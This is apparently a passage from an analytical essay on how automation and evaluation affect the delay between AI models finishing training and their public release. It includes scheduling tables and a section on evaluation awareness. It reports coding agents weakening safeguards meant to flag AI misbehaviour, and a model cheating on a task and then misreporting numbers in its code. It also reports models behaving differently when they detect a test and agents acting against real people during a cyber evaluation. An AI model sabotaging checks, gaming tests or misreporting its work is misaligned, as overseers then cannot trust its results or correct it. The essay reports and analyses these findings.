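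| Type of task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

Researchers may have changed what they gave the agents between March and October, so the increases don't measure the agents' improvement alone.

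The tasks in the last two rows directly affect the release gap, since monitoring training runs is part of post-training and writing code to serve models is part of preparing for launch. To estimate roughly how much the success rates could matter, suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person must do the whole task if the attempt fails. At a 79% success rate, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.21 × 4 = 1.34 hours, which saves about two thirds of the time. At 25%, the average is 0.5 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5 hours, which saves an eighth.

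Even if AI agents save a lot of work, the launch date may not move, because post-training also involves long stretches of computation that monitoring by an agent doesn't shorten.

For safeguards, the effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of extra staff. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment work at OpenAI, measured in working weeks, rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

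Evaluation and red teaming already rely heavily on automation. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 did work that would have taken human red teamers far longer. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also runs automated audits of its models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one part of these audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly a given state, such as awareness of being tested, influenced the model's behaviour.

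AI also helps to maintain the tests. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix its own evaluation software, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did similar work. The paper warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to test it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to flag bad behaviour by AI. A company that uses agents to speed up its safety work therefore has to spend some of the time it saves checking the agents.

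### When evaluation becomes the slowest step

The formula from the first section adds post-training (P), the longest of evaluation, safeguards and serving work (E, S and V), and the launch decision (D). The table starts from the same invented example as before and then supposes that AI cuts post-training from 30 to 15 days, safeguards from 35 to 7 and serving work from 28 to 14:

| Invented case | P | E | S | V | D | Gap from the end of pretraining |
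|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 21 | 35 | 28 | 7 | 72 days |
| AI speeds up P, S and V | 15 | 21 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 43 days |
| The same, but serving work stays slow | 15 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 50 days |
| The same as the 43-day case, but evaluation takes twice as long | 15 | 42 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 64 days |

In the second row, evaluation takes longer than safeguards or serving work, so the release waits for it. Building safeguards in one day instead of seven would not make the release any earlier. The gap, counted from the final checkpoint, falls from 42 days to 28.

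OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code makes the 50-day case plausible, since AI may speed up that work less than the rest. If evaluation grew from 21 days to 50, the gap would return to its original 72 days.

A company in the 43-day case can save time by automating more tests, but it can also run fewer of them, which competition makes tempting. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. If companies cut testing, the release gap could keep shrinking even if good evaluation takes longer.

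Starting evaluation earlier is a better way to save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training because a misaligned model could already do harm then. Early testing would also shorten the schedule. If a company finished 10 of the 21 days of evaluation before post-training ended, only 11 would remain. Serving work would then be the longest task, so the gap would fall from 43 days to 36.

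After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, though some tests can still only be run on the final checkpoint.

### Why evaluation may take longer

Testing a model that can work alone for days requires tests that last for days. Some benchmarks already let an agent work for 12 hours or more on one task. With enough computing power, testers can run many such tasks at once, but outside testers often don't have it. According to Axios, they may share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If a tester has 100 two-day tasks and can run only ten at a time, one round takes 20 days. If a fault then forces the company to change the model, the tester may need another 20 days to repeat the round.

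Someone also has to create tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. Hard cybersecurity tasks can be expensive to create. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

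METR has partly worked around the shortage by asking for information. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, along with a few of METR's own tests over ten business days. This is quicker than designing new tasks, but it depends on the company answering accurately.

Outside evaluation isn't always the last step to finish. METR (2026) dates its observations about Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. It had tested an early snapshot, so Anthropic may have spent those weeks on further training, its own tests or safeguards.

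In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings the UK AI Security Institute published in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

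A model can reason about whether it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether this awareness affects behavior. According to cheema, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

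The effect was large in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the instructions with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

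Researchers at OpenAI got a result that seems to conflict with this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate in the other. The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which gave away part of the objective.

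Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Test awareness can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is.

In either case, a tester needs extra experiments to interpret the score. Hsu and Arnesen's method compares test results with behaviour in real use, so testers can't apply it until somebody starts using the model. A company that wants this comparison before general release first needs a period of internal deployment or limited release, which lengthens the gap if it comes after the other preparations.

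Testers now also have to contain the models they test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The pause lasted about four weeks or longer. If a company in the 43-day example had waited 28 extra days for such results, its gap would have been 71 days.

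Much of this delay was a one-off, because the institute won't have to rebuild the same protections for every model. But real-time monitoring adds some work to each test.

Automation can produce far more test results than people can read. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged test takes two hours to read carefully. Five reviewers who work 40 hours a week can finish in one week. If cheaper testing lets the company run 100,000 tests, the same five people need ten weeks.

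The company can hire more reviewers, read only a sample or let another model read the runs first. These all save time, but a quick reading can miss serious problems. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

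### Why the same number of days can hide more progress

When progress speeds up, as the reader who replied to Lintz pointed out, the same delay leaves the public further behind. Counting the generations of models that a company has finished but not yet released puts a number on this:

**unreleased generations = release gap ÷ interval between generations**

If a company finishes training a new generation every 180 days and releases each one 90 days later, it has an unreleased generation half of the time, for an average of 0.5. If it finishes one every 30 days and the gap is still 90 days, it always has three unreleased generations, though measurements of the gap alone would not show the increase.

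The same formula works for Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research, but the result is then the number of generations barred from that research. The middle row of the table uses real dates. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November. The intervals were 84 and 69 days, an average of about 77.

| Interval between generations | Generations held back by a 14-day wait | Generations held back by a 90-day gap |
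|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 77 days | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 0.47 | 3 |

A fixed 14-day wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. Anthropic's researchers would be without their newest model about 8% of the time at the 180-day pace and 47% of the time at the 30-day pace. In the worst case, where work on each generation can't begin until the previous one is available for research, the wait would lengthen a 180-day cycle by 8% and a 30-day cycle by almost half. The slowdown should be smaller in practice because researchers can do much of the work with older models.

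The dates of the Mythos summaries show the problem with counting generations. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 were updates, and a company can turn one big step into three small ones by changing how it numbers its models. It also helps to measure progress directly.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

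At the newer rate, a 90-day delay covers as much improvement as 639 days (about 21 months) did before, and a 14-day delay covers as much as 99 days did. By this measure, if a company cut its gap from seven months to two, its public model would still be further behind its best one than in 2023. But these figures come from one company and one kind of text, and prediction error falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that a model's useful abilities grow seven times as fast.

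A longer gap for one model need not slow the next, because a company can continue to develop other models while it holds one back. In August, after OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by a further 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

### What forecasters expect

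Delaney and Acharya predicted in August 2025 that the gap between internal and public abilities could widen and that companies might never release some important systems. Their early example of a tool that a company keeps for itself is a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data for its engineers.

Shlegeris worries most about the period when AI automates research, because outsiders might then learn about a model only after the company has made irreversible decisions.

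The forecasts differ on what two equally advanced companies will do if each has a model that is very useful for research. Shlegeris's argument implies that both will release their models quickly to avoid losing customers. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company gains more by using such a model than by selling it to competitors, which gives both companies a reason not to release theirs, even though neither has a lead. The general release of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 supports Shlegeris's argument, at least for models that provide moderate help with research. It is weaker evidence about systems that could do most of the research themselves, because selling one of those would help rivals much more.

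Neither forecast covered in much detail the reason OpenAI and Anthropic gave in the autumn, that their models or safeguards weren't good enough to release. Such a delay could happen to a company whether or not it leads its competitors. Automation would shorten the delay only if AI helped fix the fault, and OpenAI chose not to fix GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".
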